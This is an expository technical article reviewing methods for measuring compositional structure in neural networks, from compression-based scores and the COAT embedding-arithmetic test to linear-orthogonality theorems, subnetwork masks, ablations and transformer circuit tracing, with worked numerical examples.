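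If six vectors take 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits to encode, the total is 18. The final network would need about 1 bit for each vector, or 6 in all, so the other 12 bits estimate the complexity of the function it has learned. A simple function adds little to the total because the network can learn it from a few examples.

The first languages came from pairs of networks that communicated about 64 objects, each with two attributes that could take eight values. Each message was two symbols from a set of eight. Some pairs had ordinary training and others had iterated learning, in which experimenters periodically reset the networks and begin retraining them on the previous generation's messages. This favours codes that are easy to learn. Over five runs, the languages from ordinary training scored 1, the lowest possible value, and those from iterated learning scored higher. Topographic similarity gave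 the same ranking.

Elmoznino and colleagues consider it an advantage that the numbers have a fixed meaning, with 1 indicating an entirely arbitrary mapping. They calculate K(Z) as 64 objects times 6 bits, or 384 bits. A lookup table that assigns one of the 64 objects to each message also takes 384 bits, so it does score 1. In a perfectly regular code, each of the eight symbols has one meaning in each of the two positions. That makes 16 entries of 3 bits, or 48 bits, and a score of 8. (*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a general argument that compositional codes have much lower bounds on their complexity than typical arbitrary ones.)

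But this calculation counts each object once, although the data contained 50 messages per object. If K(Z) covered all 3,200 pairs, it would be 19,200 bits, and the same lookup table would score 50. So a score of 1 has this meaning only when each object is counted once.

In their second experiment, Elmoznino and colleagues addressed an old dispute in linguistics about whether all natural languages are equally compositional. They used a language model to translate 414,010 English photo captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. They used each sentence's vector from a multilingual embedding model as a proxy for its meaning. They assumed that K(Z) was the same for all four languages, which let them compare the languages but not calculate absolute scores. With German set to 1, the four scores were about equal, with Japanese slightly higher. Topographic similarity was close to zero for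 most of the languages and −0.2 for Japanese.

This is at best weak support for the view that all languages are equally compositional. The sentences were machine translations of the same captions, and a multilingual embedding model is meant to give translations similar vectors, which may be why the scores are similar. Elmoznino and colleagues also kept the model's pretrained word embeddings and retrained only the later layers, so the estimate includes the information needed to specify how words combine but not what each word means. They acknowledge that the vectors are probably a flawed substitute for what people understand by a sentence.

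### Estimating C(Z) for a trained network

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, because no general procedure can establish that a program is the shortest one. Researchers have to use the best compression they can find, and *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) describes ordinary compression algorithms as a common substitute. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that prequential coding requires the sender and receiver to already share a learning algorithm, including the network's architecture, initialisation and training method. The resulting code length depends on these choices.

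Because C(Z) is a ratio, small errors in compression can change the score a lot. Suppose that in the example with ten words, our compressor needed 640 bits for the word vectors instead of 320. Its estimate of K(Z) would be 0.3% too high, but the score would fall from 312 to 157.

The score also depends on the assumed form of the program. Sentences consist of discrete symbols, so a network that represents brightness or position on a continuous scale needs large corrections and gets a low score, even if it combines brightness with shape in a perfectly regular way. Elmoznino and colleagues restrict the definition to discrete parts but suggest that it could be extended to continuous ones.

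Elmoznino and colleagues outline an estimator for networks whose parts are unknown, but they do not build it. An encoder network would turn each vector into a string of symbols, and a decoder network would rebuild the vector from the string. A third network would learn which strings are common. Training would minimise the total number of bits needed to encode the strings and the corrections to the rebuilt vectors. Prequential coding would then estimate the complexity of the language and the function. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that such systems are often unstable in training, and that the result might be sensitive to the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data. They have not tested their hypothesis that networks with a higher C(Z) generalise better to new combinations.

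No later work appears to provide the missing estimator. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) train networks to develop compact, informative codes, but they use topographic similarity to measure how compositional the codes are.

Natural language autoencoders come closer in form. One network describes a language model's internal vector in English, and another turns the description back into a vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the English text replaces the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), both networks start as copies of Qwen3-8B, the model whose vectors they describe, and training rewards accurate reconstruction.

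This doesn't estimate C(Z), however. The researchers chose English, which may not give the shortest description. The network that rebuilds the vectors also starts with everything Qwen3-8B has learned, so the function is far from simple. An accurate reconstruction shows that the description carries the information, but extracting it might require a very complicated function.

#### A different quantity

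*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a score for how much new structure appears when parts are considered together. It compares the best model of the whole, m_x, with the best models of its two parts, m_a and m_b. The score is K(m_x | m_a, m_b), the information needed to specify the model of the whole given the models of the parts.

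Their main example is a computer program and its library of reusable functions. Suppose two pieces of code each contain the same block of 100 characters, and that turning the block into a function adds 10 characters plus 5 for each use. Using the function would take 115 characters instead of 100 for one piece alone, but 120 instead of 200 for both. The best library for the whole program therefore includes the function, while the best library for either piece alone does not. The score is roughly the length of the function's description. It would be about zero if the two pieces had nothing in common, or if one piece's library already served both.

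In a test of the definition, strings of 128 symbols evolved to score highly at several scales had more deeply nested patterns than strings evolved only to have as much structure as possible. Results were similar for small images, which looked more unified, but the image experiment had only three runs.

Someone would still have to choose the parts before applying this score to a network's vectors. In the experiments, the researchers divided each string into halves, quarters and so on, and each image into quadrants. They conjecture that the natural division of an object is the one that gives the highest total score, but leave this open. They also say they have not shown how stable the scores are when the compression method changes.

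### Counting how often parts are reused

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, are more interested in whether a network reuses parts elsewhere than in whether those parts shorten a description. They propose a primitive reuse index, which would measure how often a network's learned primitives, including operations such as comparing two distances, appear across different families of tasks. A high index would indicate general-purpose parts, and a low one would suggest parts that serve only one kind of task.

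They give no formula for the index. One simple version would be the share of task families in which each primitive appears, averaged over the primitives. If a network had two primitives and used one in all four task families and the other in only one, the index would be (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625.

The proposal is untested. Momennejad and Raileanu report no values of the index for any network and no evidence that it predicts success on new tasks. They cite a 2026 study that suggests how one might start. In it, Lippl and others found vectors inside a language model that corresponded to steps in a route-planning problem, such as finding the nearest city. When they added one of these vectors while the model worked on a different kind of problem, including mathematics competition questions, the same step appeared in its answer. This shows that an operation can be induced in a new setting, but the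 index would need to count how often the model uses the operation there without an added vector.

It would also need a rule for deciding when two operations are the same. If "compare two numbers" and "compare two distances" count as one primitive, the index is higher than if they count as two. A component that performs a routine operation in every task, such as copying the previous word, would get the maximum score even if the model solved each task by a separate memorised procedure. Momennejad and Raileanu suggest supplementing the index with ablation, to see whether removing a primitive causes the expected failures.

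## Can parts of an embedding be swapped to represent a new combination?

If a network reuses its parts, we should be able to take one part out of an embedding, put in another, and get the embedding of a different object. In the regular code from the earlier example, the red circle is (1, 1), the red square is (1, 3), the blue circle is (4, 1) and the blue square is (4, 3). To turn the blue circle into a blue square, we add the red square and subtract the red circle:

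(4, 1) + (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (4, 3)

The result is exactly the blue square. Subtracting the red circle from the red square gives (0, 2), the step from a circle to a square, and the same step turns a blue circle into a blue square.

This is the same arithmetic as predicting a missing object from the others, but the experimenter needs only two pairs of inputs that differ in the same way, not a full list of parts. The test also works if the network mixes colour and shape in every number. Suppose it stores the sum and the difference of the two numbers. The blue circle becomes (5, 3), the red square (4, −2), the red circle (2, 0) and the blue square (7, 1). The swap still gives the right answer.

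A constant code, which gives every object the same embedding, also passes, since 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. A near miss is hard to interpret without other objects for comparison. In the altered code, where the blue square is at (4, 5), the swap gives (4, 3), which is 2 away from both the blue square and the blue circle.

### Scenes with several objects

*COAT* (Xie, Morcos and colleagues, 2022) deals with both problems by adding wrong candidates and a comparison with random pictures. The Compositional Object Algebra Test uses computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects. Each test case has four pictures, A to D. B shows the same scene as A with some objects added, such as two blue cubes, and D shows the same scene as C with those objects added in the same places. The embedding of B, minus that of A, plus that of C, should be close to that of D.

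Raw pixels can pass this test if the objects don't overlap. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 9 in A, where it shows the background, and 2 in B, where it shows a new cube. If it also shows the background in C, then B − A + C gives 2 − 9 + 9 = 2, which is correct. But if a sphere with a brightness of 5 covers that spot in C, the sphere will hide the cube in D. The correct brightness is then 5, but the formula gives 2 − 9 + 5 = −2. Xie and colleagues therefore searched 100,000 scenes for 1,600 test cases with a lot of overlap.

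For each D they made seven wrong candidates. One lacks an object, one has a different object, and four each have an object with the wrong colour, material, shape or size. The last is made by doing the arithmetic on pixels. A model passes against a wrong candidate if its prediction is closer to D significantly more than half the time. With 1,600 cases, about 53% is enough, so a pass shows only that the model doesn't ignore the detail completely. A constant embedding fails because every candidate is equally close.

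Models that pass all seven comparisons get a score:

COAT = 1 − (distance from the prediction to D) / (average distance from the prediction to random scenes)

In the altered code, the prediction is 2 away from the blue square and on average 2.87 away from the other three objects, so the score is 1 − 2 / 2.87 = 0.30. The regular code scores 1. A second version of the score uses the angle between the step from A to B and the step from C to D instead of the distance, so the steps only need to point in the same direction.

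The scores in the table are percentages. Slot attention and IODINE are object-centric networks with slots, and MoCo v2 learns to recognise altered versions of the same picture.

| Representation | Distance score | Angle score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, scenes without overlap | 97.2 | 73.2 |
| Raw pixels | 75.5 | 36.3 |
| Slot attention | 48.6 | 21.5 |
| Slot attention, duplicate slots removed | 60.7 | 31.2 |
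| Slot attention, duplicate and invisible slots removed | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| IODINE | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| MoCo v2 | failed | 14.1 |
| Autoencoders | failed | failed |

No model clearly beat raw pixels without added fixes. Slot attention scored 95.5% on the usual measure for such networks, which compares the outlines of its slots with those of the actual objects. But it often used two slots for the same object, and its unused slots had different contents in different scenes, which caused errors in the arithmetic. Xie and colleagues could fix the second problem only by using the part of the network that turns slots back into pictures. Even with both fixes, the distance score fell to 64.8 when the training scenes contained cluttered objects of the same colour and material.

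Raw pixels score 75.5 despite obvious errors in their prediction because most of the picture is the same in C and D, so even a flawed prediction is much closer to D than to a random scene. A prediction that repeated C might also score well, and would be a useful extra baseline.

Xie and colleagues also calculated Andreas's tree reconstruction error for some of these networks, with a transformer as the composition function. Three of the four autoencoders had errors between 2.15 and 2.75, about the same as the best version of slot attention (2.37), even though the autoencoders had failed COAT. The flexible composition function and differences in scale between the networks may explain the similar errors.

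### When generalisation requires addition

The swap test assumes that a compositional embedding adds its parts, and a network that multiplied them would fail. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that addition is unavoidable in one common setting. An encoder turns pictures into embeddings and stays fixed. For each concept, such as colour or shape, the experimenter trains a linear readout on some of the possible combinations and wants it to work on the rest. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

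- **Divisibility:** the readouts can give every combination of answers, so some region of the embedding space counts as both "blue" and "square".
- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readouts are right about every combination, including the missing ones.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

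Transferability implies divisibility, so the second and third requirements are the substantive ones.

The theorem applies to k concepts with two values each. The readouts learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors, on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises giving the right answer a low probability. If all three requirements hold, then each embedding z is a sum of one vector per concept, and the steps for different concepts are orthogonal (at right angles):

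z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k, where u_i depends only on the value of concept i

(step for concept i) · (step for concept j) = 0, for any two different concepts

A concept's step is the difference between its two vectors. The first condition means every swap works exactly. The regular code also satisfies the second condition, because its colour step is (3, 0), its shape step is (0, 2), and their dot product is 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0.

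Uselis and colleagues prove this for two rules about training sets. The first permits any set that contains one more than half of the combinations. The second permits any set that consists of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, the first rule requires 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second only 11. For our four objects, both rules permit any three.

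#### Why the steps must be equal and orthogonal

If a straight boundary can separate two groups, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the boundary with the widest gap on either side. The proof assumes the readout has reached this boundary. For the table, we leave out the blue circle and train a colour readout on the other three objects. In the slanted code, each embedding is exactly the sum of its colour and shape parts, but the colour step (3, 0) and shape step (2, 2) are not orthogonal.

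| | Regular code | Altered code | Slanted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| red square | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| blue square | (4, 3) | (4, 5) | (5, 2) |
| blue circle (left out) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Boundary between red and blue | x = 2.5 | 3x + 2y = 15.5 | x = 3.5 |
| Answer for the blue circle | blue | red | red |

In the altered code, the irregular position of the blue square tilts the boundary, which puts the blue circle on the wrong side. In the slanted code, squares are further right than circles, so a boundary halfway between the red and blue squares is too far right for the circles. This code passes the swap test, since (3, 0) + (2, 2) − (0, 0) = (5, 2), but its readout still misclassifies the missing object.

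The general proof has four steps:

1. Stability means that each concept has a single readout, whichever permitted set the experimenter used.
2. Some permitted sets contain only one blue object, which must then lie exactly at the edge of the gap. Every blue object is the only one in some permitted set, and the same goes for red objects. All blue objects therefore get the same colour score, whatever their shape.
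3. The widest gap lies along the shortest line from the lone object to the region spanned by the others. Because the readouts for other concepts also give constant scores, this line must end at the object that differs only in colour. The step from red to blue is therefore always the same.
4. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so the shape step can't have any component along the colour step. The two are orthogonal.

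Conversely, in this setting, the readouts will generalise from any permitted set if the embeddings are additive and the steps are orthogonal.

A separate result shows that an embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, however many values each concept has. For example, three concepts with two values each have eight combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few for three linear readouts.

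### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing vision models come to this structure, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. Each of the three main sets of pictures has one picture for every combination of its chosen concepts. One set shows 68 animals against 64 backgrounds in three sizes and three textures, which makes 39,168 pictures.

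To find the vector for "small", they average the embeddings of all the small animals, after subtracting the overall mean. They then rebuild each embedding by adding the vectors for its animal, background, size and texture. The score is the share of the variation that the sums explain:

R² = 1 − (total squared error) / (total squared distance from the mean)

For the altered code, the total error is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the total squared distance from the mean is 20, so R² is 0.95. But R² can be high because one concept accounts for most of the variation. If blue objects were 30 to the right of red ones instead of 3, the total squared distance would be 911 and R² would rise to 0.999, even though the irregularity in shape would be unchanged.

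Uselis and colleagues avoid this by whitening the embeddings, or rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Both versions of the altered code then score 0.95. In one of their constructed examples, an embedding with no information about the second of two concepts had an R² of 0.991, which whitening reduced to 0.564. They also project the embeddings onto the directions that the trained readouts use, to exclude information about anything but the chosen concepts.

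The trained models scored between about 0.4 and 0.6. A version of CLIP with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and each trained model beat it on every set of pictures. The structure the theorem requires is therefore only partly present. The relatively high score for random weights may reflect regularities in the pictures, which also gave raw pixels a good score on COAT.

#### Are the steps orthogonal?

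For each pair of concepts, Uselis and colleagues calculated the average absolute cosine similarity between their vectors. It was 0.09 to 0.12 for different concepts and 0.53 to 0.55 for values of the same concept. With random weights, it was 0.32 for different concepts.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In 768 dimensions, which several of the models use, the absolute cosine between two random directions averages about 0.03, and the models' concept vectors overlap more than that. The comparison with random weights is better evidence that training makes the concepts more independent.

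#### Does the structure predict accuracy?

To test generalisation, Uselis and colleagues trained a linear readout for each concept on 10% of the combinations and measured its accuracy on combinations left out of training. On all three sets of pictures, models with a higher R² tended to be more accurate, and the model with random weights was near the bottom on both. The trend held when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where most models were close to perfect accuracy.

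They found the same trend when they replaced the trained readouts with caption embeddings. The weights for "cat" were then CLIP's embedding of the text "a photo of a cat". One of the two image sets in this test shows unusual combinations of adjectives and nouns.

But the two measures are not independent, because both depend on the readouts. Uselis and colleagues calculate R² only in the directions that the readouts use, so a model with poor readouts may get a lower R² partly because the readouts pick out the wrong directions. Training the readouts on more data raises R², even though the embeddings stay the same. The ranking of the models hardly changes, which is reassuring, but a model that is better in general could do well on both measures for other reasons.

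The combinations may also be new only to the readouts, because the encoders were trained on huge collections of pictures that could include similar ones. *Beyond Decodability* (2025) avoids this problem by training networks from scratch. Linear readouts could often recover the concepts from these networks, but the embeddings were not sums of parts, and the networks failed on new combinations. Additive structure appeared only when the training data was very diverse. These results support the link between additive structure and generalisation, although diverse data could improve each separately.

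Additive structure can also appear when training leaves no new combinations to generalise to. In another experiment, Uselis and colleagues removed the encoder and optimised the embeddings directly, along with the readouts, to fit up to 100,000 combinations. In most settings R² was at least 0.7. So ordinary training for classification may favour sums of parts, and finding such sums in a model does not prove that it can handle new combinations.

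### How far the theorem reaches

Stability is a very strong requirement because the probabilities must be identical for every input, even when the training sets contain different sets of 11 combinations. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation and show that without it, linear readouts can recover every concept perfectly from constructed embeddings whose R² is as low as 0.32. The altered code is a milder case. The boundaries x = 2.5 for colour and y = 2 for shape classify all four objects correctly, but training on only three objects may not produce them.

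The theorem also has no approximate version, so it can't be used to work out how accurate a model with an R² of 0.5 can be, or how much R² must rise to halve errors. "Requires" in the paper's title therefore applies to perfect and perfectly stable generalisation. No real model has achieved that, and the evidence for the models people use is the correlation.

#### Non-linear readouts

Uselis and colleagues consider only linear readouts because a sufficiently flexible one could act as a lookup table, memorising the answer for each embedding. This restriction still allows most classifiers, since they end in a linear layer and everything before that layer can count as the encoder. But the result then applies only to the last representation before the answer. An earlier layer could use something like the XOR code, which later layers convert into a sum.

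A network may also store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This works best if only a few concepts are present at a time. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that a straight boundary between concepts may not stay straight in superposition. Linear readouts can then fail even though the embedding is still a sum of concept vectors. Methods that search for a small set of concepts to explain each embedding can recover the concepts. Such a network combines its parts by addition, but it can't meet the theorem's requirements, because it can't have more orthogonal steps than dimensions.

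Naming each concept is also a particularly easy task for a linear readout. *The Impact of Task Structure, Representational Geometry, and Learning Mechanism* proves that a linear readout on a fixed representation can generalise only by adding up contributions from the parts and from the combinations of parts that it has seen. Suppose the readout must give +1 for a red circle or a blue square and −1 for a red square or a blue circle. If it adds separate contributions for colour and shape, and has learned the right scores for the other three objects, its score for the blue square is the red square's score plus the blue circle's minus the red circle's, which is −1 + (−1) − 1 = −3 instead of +1. Even a perfectly regular embedding doesn't help with this task unless a non-linear step follows it.

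#### The choice of concepts

The experimenter has to name the concepts, as with tree reconstruction error. Suppose we describe the regular code using the parts of the XOR code, which are colour and whether the object is one of "red circle or blue square". The second part has no vector of its own, because the average embedding is (2.5, 2) for both of its values. With this description, the whitened R², calculated without the projection onto the readouts, falls from 1 to 0.5. A score in the range of the real models can therefore come from either a perfectly additive code described with the wrong concepts or a code that is only half additive.

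#### Which attribute belongs to which object

A list of concepts also doesn't record which attribute belongs to which object. An embedding that adds up the objects is the same for a red circle and a blue square as for a red square and a blue circle, which is why Andreas avoided addition in his communication experiment. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their main tests describe each picture by a single set of values, such as one animal and one background.

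COAT uses scenes with several objects but would not detect whether an embedding records which attributes belong to which object. Suppose an embedding only counted how many objects were red, blue, cubes and so on. Adding two blue cubes would always change the counts in the same way, so the swap would work perfectly. The counts would also be different if an object were missing or had the wrong colour. None of the seven wrong candidates exchanges attributes between two objects, which is the one change that would leave the counts the same.

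## Does a network keep each subroutine in a separate set of weights?

An undivided block of weights can produce an embedding that is a sum of parts. Lepori and colleagues looked at the weights to find out whether the mechanism has parts too. They call a network structurally compositional to the degree that it divides a task into subroutines and runs each one on its own subnetwork, a subset of the weights.

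One of their tasks uses pictures of simple shapes. The rule is that one shape is inside another and the two touch. A network sees four pictures, three of which follow the rule, and has to pick the odd one out. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could match each picture against a learned template. The test has four steps:

1. Train a network on the combined rule, then freeze its weights.
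2. Train a mask for one subroutine, such as "inside". The mask keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero, and training looks for a small set of weights that can still find the odd picture when only "inside" matters.
3. Test this subnetwork on cases where the odd picture breaks only the "inside" rule, and on cases where it breaks only the "touching" rule.
4. Remove the subnetwork from the full network (an ablation) and test the remaining weights on both kinds of case.

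The accuracies in this table are invented to show what to expect. Guessing gives 25%.

| Weights in use | Separate: inside | Separate: touching | Entangled: inside | Entangled: touching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| only the "inside" subnetwork | 95% | 30% | 95% | 93% |
| all except that subnetwork | 28% | 92% | 27% | 29% |

A subnetwork that can only check "inside" can do no better than chance on the touching cases, because all four pictures have one shape inside another. Lepori and colleagues subtract accuracy on the other subroutine from accuracy on the target subroutine. In the separate solution, the difference is 65 points for the subnetwork and −64 for the network that remains when it is removed. In the entangled solution, the differences are 2 and −2, because the weights needed for one rule are also needed for the other.

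### Results in vision and language

The vision tasks covered all three pairings of three subroutines (inside, touching and the number of shapes). The language tasks used sets of four sentences, with rules about the grammatical number (singular or plural) of a subject and its verb, or of a reflexive pronoun such as "themselves" and the noun it refers to. Lepori and colleagues left out the vision transformer, so the vision results come from two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and a wider version of it. The language results come from a small version of BERT.

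Lepori and colleagues plot the accuracy differences instead of listing them, and report significance tests. The subnetworks often did better on their own subroutine, and removing a subnetwork often left the other subroutine intact. Pretraining made the language results more consistent but had no clear benefit in vision. It may have helped in language because a pretrained language model has already had to keep track of singular and plural.

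These experiments don't settle whether networks with separate subroutines generalise better. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) suggests that they can. On tasks that compose several functions, networks with modular wiring were about as accurate as other architectures on familiar data and much more accurate on out-of-distribution data. But a network with modular wiring differs from an ordinary network in which researchers find separate subnetworks by applying a mask.

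### Separate copies of the same operation

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) introduced the mask test in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to look for two properties. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different operations, and it reuses weights if it uses the same ones wherever it needs a given operation.

To test for reuse, they trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The table shows the accuracy on each sum with a mask trained on the first sum. Random guessing gives 1% accuracy.

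| Weights in use | Recurrent: first sum | Recurrent: second sum | Feedforward: first sum | Feedforward: second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| only the first sum's subnetwork | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| all except that subnetwork | 2% | 100% | 20% | 94% |

This almost exactly matches the pattern for separate subroutines in the invented example. But both subnetworks do addition, so the networks learned the same operation twice. A high score on Lepori and colleagues' test therefore doesn't show that a network reuses its parts.

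Csordás and colleagues found some specialisation. When a network had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than in the first and last. They are wary of measuring modularity by overlap, since nobody knows how much sharing to expect. The measured overlap also depends on the formula. The multiplication subnetwork was 3.8 times the size of the addition subnetwork. If addition used 100 weights and multiplication used those 100 plus 280 others, the shared weights would be 26% of all the weights in use but 100% of the smaller subnetwork.

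Csordás and colleagues also applied masks to networks trained on SCAN. They first trained the networks on the random split, so that the weights could handle every kind of command, and then trained a mask on data in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words, and in the recurrent network the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. They concluded that the networks had special weights for particular combinations, and so had not learned general rules.

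This conclusion seems too strong to me. Mask training rewards any small set of weights that handles the examples used to train the mask, and a few weights may be enough to produce a lone "jump". The mask could therefore isolate a shortcut in a network that normally applies a general rule.

### Can a mask create the function it finds?

Suppose five links carry the same input x to an output, with random weights of 0.7, −1.2, 1.5, −0.9 and 0.3. Together they produce 0.4x. If a mask keeps only the weights 0.7 and 0.3, the remaining subnetwork copies its input exactly, even though the full network doesn't and the weights were never trained. There are only 32 possible masks for five weights, and about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand.

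The same thing happens on a large scale. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 that is as accurate as a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes subnetworks that can translate. With pretrained word embeddings, the best one reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark. Finding a subnetwork that can check whether one shape is inside another is therefore weak evidence that the full network performs that check.

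Mask training penalises the number of weights kept. This stops the mask from keeping the whole network, which would succeed on both subroutines. But the penalty doesn't rule out invented functions, since the mask in the example produced one while keeping only two weights.

Ablation gives better evidence that the full network uses the function found with the mask. If the mask had created that function, the full network would not have been using it, so removing its weights shouldn't damage one subroutine and spare the other. If accuracy on "inside" falls to 28% while accuracy on "touching" stays at 92%, the full network must have depended on those weights mainly for "inside".

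Lepori and colleagues also ran their test on networks with random weights, to see what masks can do without any learned subroutines. For ResNet50, three of the six ablation results on vision tasks did not differ from this control: those for both subroutines of the inside-and-touching task, and for the number subroutine of the number-and-touching task. So the ResNet50 evidence for the inside-and-touching task depends on the subnetwork test, which is more open to the objection.

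#### Partial ablations

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) think it very unlikely that subnetworks found by learned masks reflect the network's real mechanisms, even when the ablation succeeds, because the method tries no ablations other than the masks. If the discarded weights play no part, removing any of them, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Suppose two discarded weights contribute +4 and −4 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, so a mask can discard them, but removing only one shifts the output by 4.

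They illustrate the danger with a lookup table. For each input, someone could invent a small set of weights that gives the network's answer and declare all the other sets irrelevant. This would reproduce every answer, but the sets could be built without looking inside the network. The trick fails if the answer must stay the same whichever irrelevant sets are present, because the sets would interfere with each other.

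Bushnaq and colleagues built this requirement into a method that divides a network's weights into simple components, then searches for the most damaging ways to ablate the components that seem unnecessary. They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The components were often easy to interpret, but the requirement held only in part. The change in the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence (0 means no change), was 0.83 after about 20 steps of searching for a damaging ablation and 40.2 after 320. The researchers also don't know how much robustness to demand, since a strict enough search can exploit random noise in weights that hardly matter.

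#### Functions that share neurons

A mask can also miss subroutines that are separate. Suppose a network measures "inside" as a and "touching" as b, but one neuron has activity a + b and another has activity a − b. Removing either neuron damages both subroutines. An experimenter who first adds and subtracts the two activities gets 2a and 2b, and can then remove either without affecting the other.

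Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether different tasks rely on separate parts of recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Their score is high if each of two ablations damages a different task and spares the other. In networks with one type of neuron, removing separate groups of neurons scored 0.00. Removing separate directions scored 0.37 when the directions came from a rotation of the network's activity, and 0.47 when they came from a more flexible linear transformation. Networks with another type of neuron scored 0.59 even for separate groups of neurons.

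Saha and colleagues learned the transformations by training on the tasks, so the transformations too could have created some of the separation. Their ablation tests on new data make this less likely. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that masks over individual weights, like masks over neurons, are tied to the units the network happens to have.

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) masks whole neurons or channels, because masks over individual weights can preserve a network's predictions and still produce subnetworks that overlap heavily. Masking these larger units makes clean separation easier to achieve, but it would miss the functions that Saha and colleagues found. A failure to find separate subnetworks may therefore be due more to the choice of units than to the network itself.

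### A subnetwork that generalises better than the whole

A network that fails a benchmark may still have the right parts. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used masks to look for such parts in small transformers they trained to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

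| Task and new position | Full network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Logical formulas, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

Kumon and Yanaka trained the masks on some sentences of the new type and tested them on others, so the masks could have supplied what the networks had not learned. They cite earlier evidence that such masks learn little of a task themselves, and their own results give this some support. As the original network trained for longer, the translation subnetwork for indirect objects kept improving, while the full network improved only slightly. This suggests that training gradually built something useful into the weights, regardless of what the mask added.

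Kumon and Yanaka then tested what the subnetworks relied on. They altered the vectors in every layer so that no linear readout could identify a chosen grammatical feature from them better than chance. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced accuracy on indirect objects almost to zero, but removing only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects reduced it much less. A compositional solution should have failed completely in the second case, so they conclude that the subnetwork also used a non-compositional method. In translation, its accuracy without the grammatical information stopped changing after about 200 of the 500 passes through the training data, which suggests that it learned this method early.

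The conclusion depends on how complete the removal was. To check this, Kumon and Yanaka trained a classifier to recover the removed labels, and in almost every condition it got no sentence entirely right. But a sentence counted as correct only if every label in it was correct, so the network could still have had some of the information.

Adding training sentences with relative clauses attached to direct and indirect objects raised the full network's accuracy on indirect objects by about 40 percentage points. Most of this gain disappeared when Kumon and Yanaka removed the information about phrases that describe indirect objects. The extra examples apparently led the network to use the grammar.

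### Tracing a complete circuit

Another way to avoid the problem of invented functions is to follow the computation step by step in the intact network. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, did this for a transformer with two layers that read the input and two that write the output. Each problem defines some symbols and operations and asks for a new combination. For example:

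- The definitions are A = red, B = blue, C = green and D = pink.
- The example of the operation S is C S D = pink green, so S swaps its two arguments.
- The question is B S A, and the answer is "red blue".

The network solved 98% of 2,000 new problems. None of the problems repeated a whole set of definitions from training, so the network could not simply recall the answers.

Tang and colleagues traced the answer back through the network's attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a sequence. For this example, the heads they identified would work as follows:

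1. One head marks each defined symbol with its place in the question. A is third and B is first.
2. Another passes these marks to the colours, so red is marked "third" and blue "first".
3. Two heads work out where each colour in the example of S came from. Pink came from D, in third place, and green from C, in first place.
4. A head in the output layers reads the example's result in order, and finds that the first colour should come from third place.
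5. The last head looks for the colour marked "third" and produces "red". The network then repeats steps 4 and 5 to get "blue".

Ablations supported this account. When Tang and colleagues disabled the head in step 1 and another that does a similar job, the later heads lost the information about places in the question. In a more specific test, they swapped only the marks for A and B, and the last head switched from red to blue, as the account predicts. Random damage would be unlikely to have this effect. However, because several heads share each job, the swap only partly changed the network's answers.

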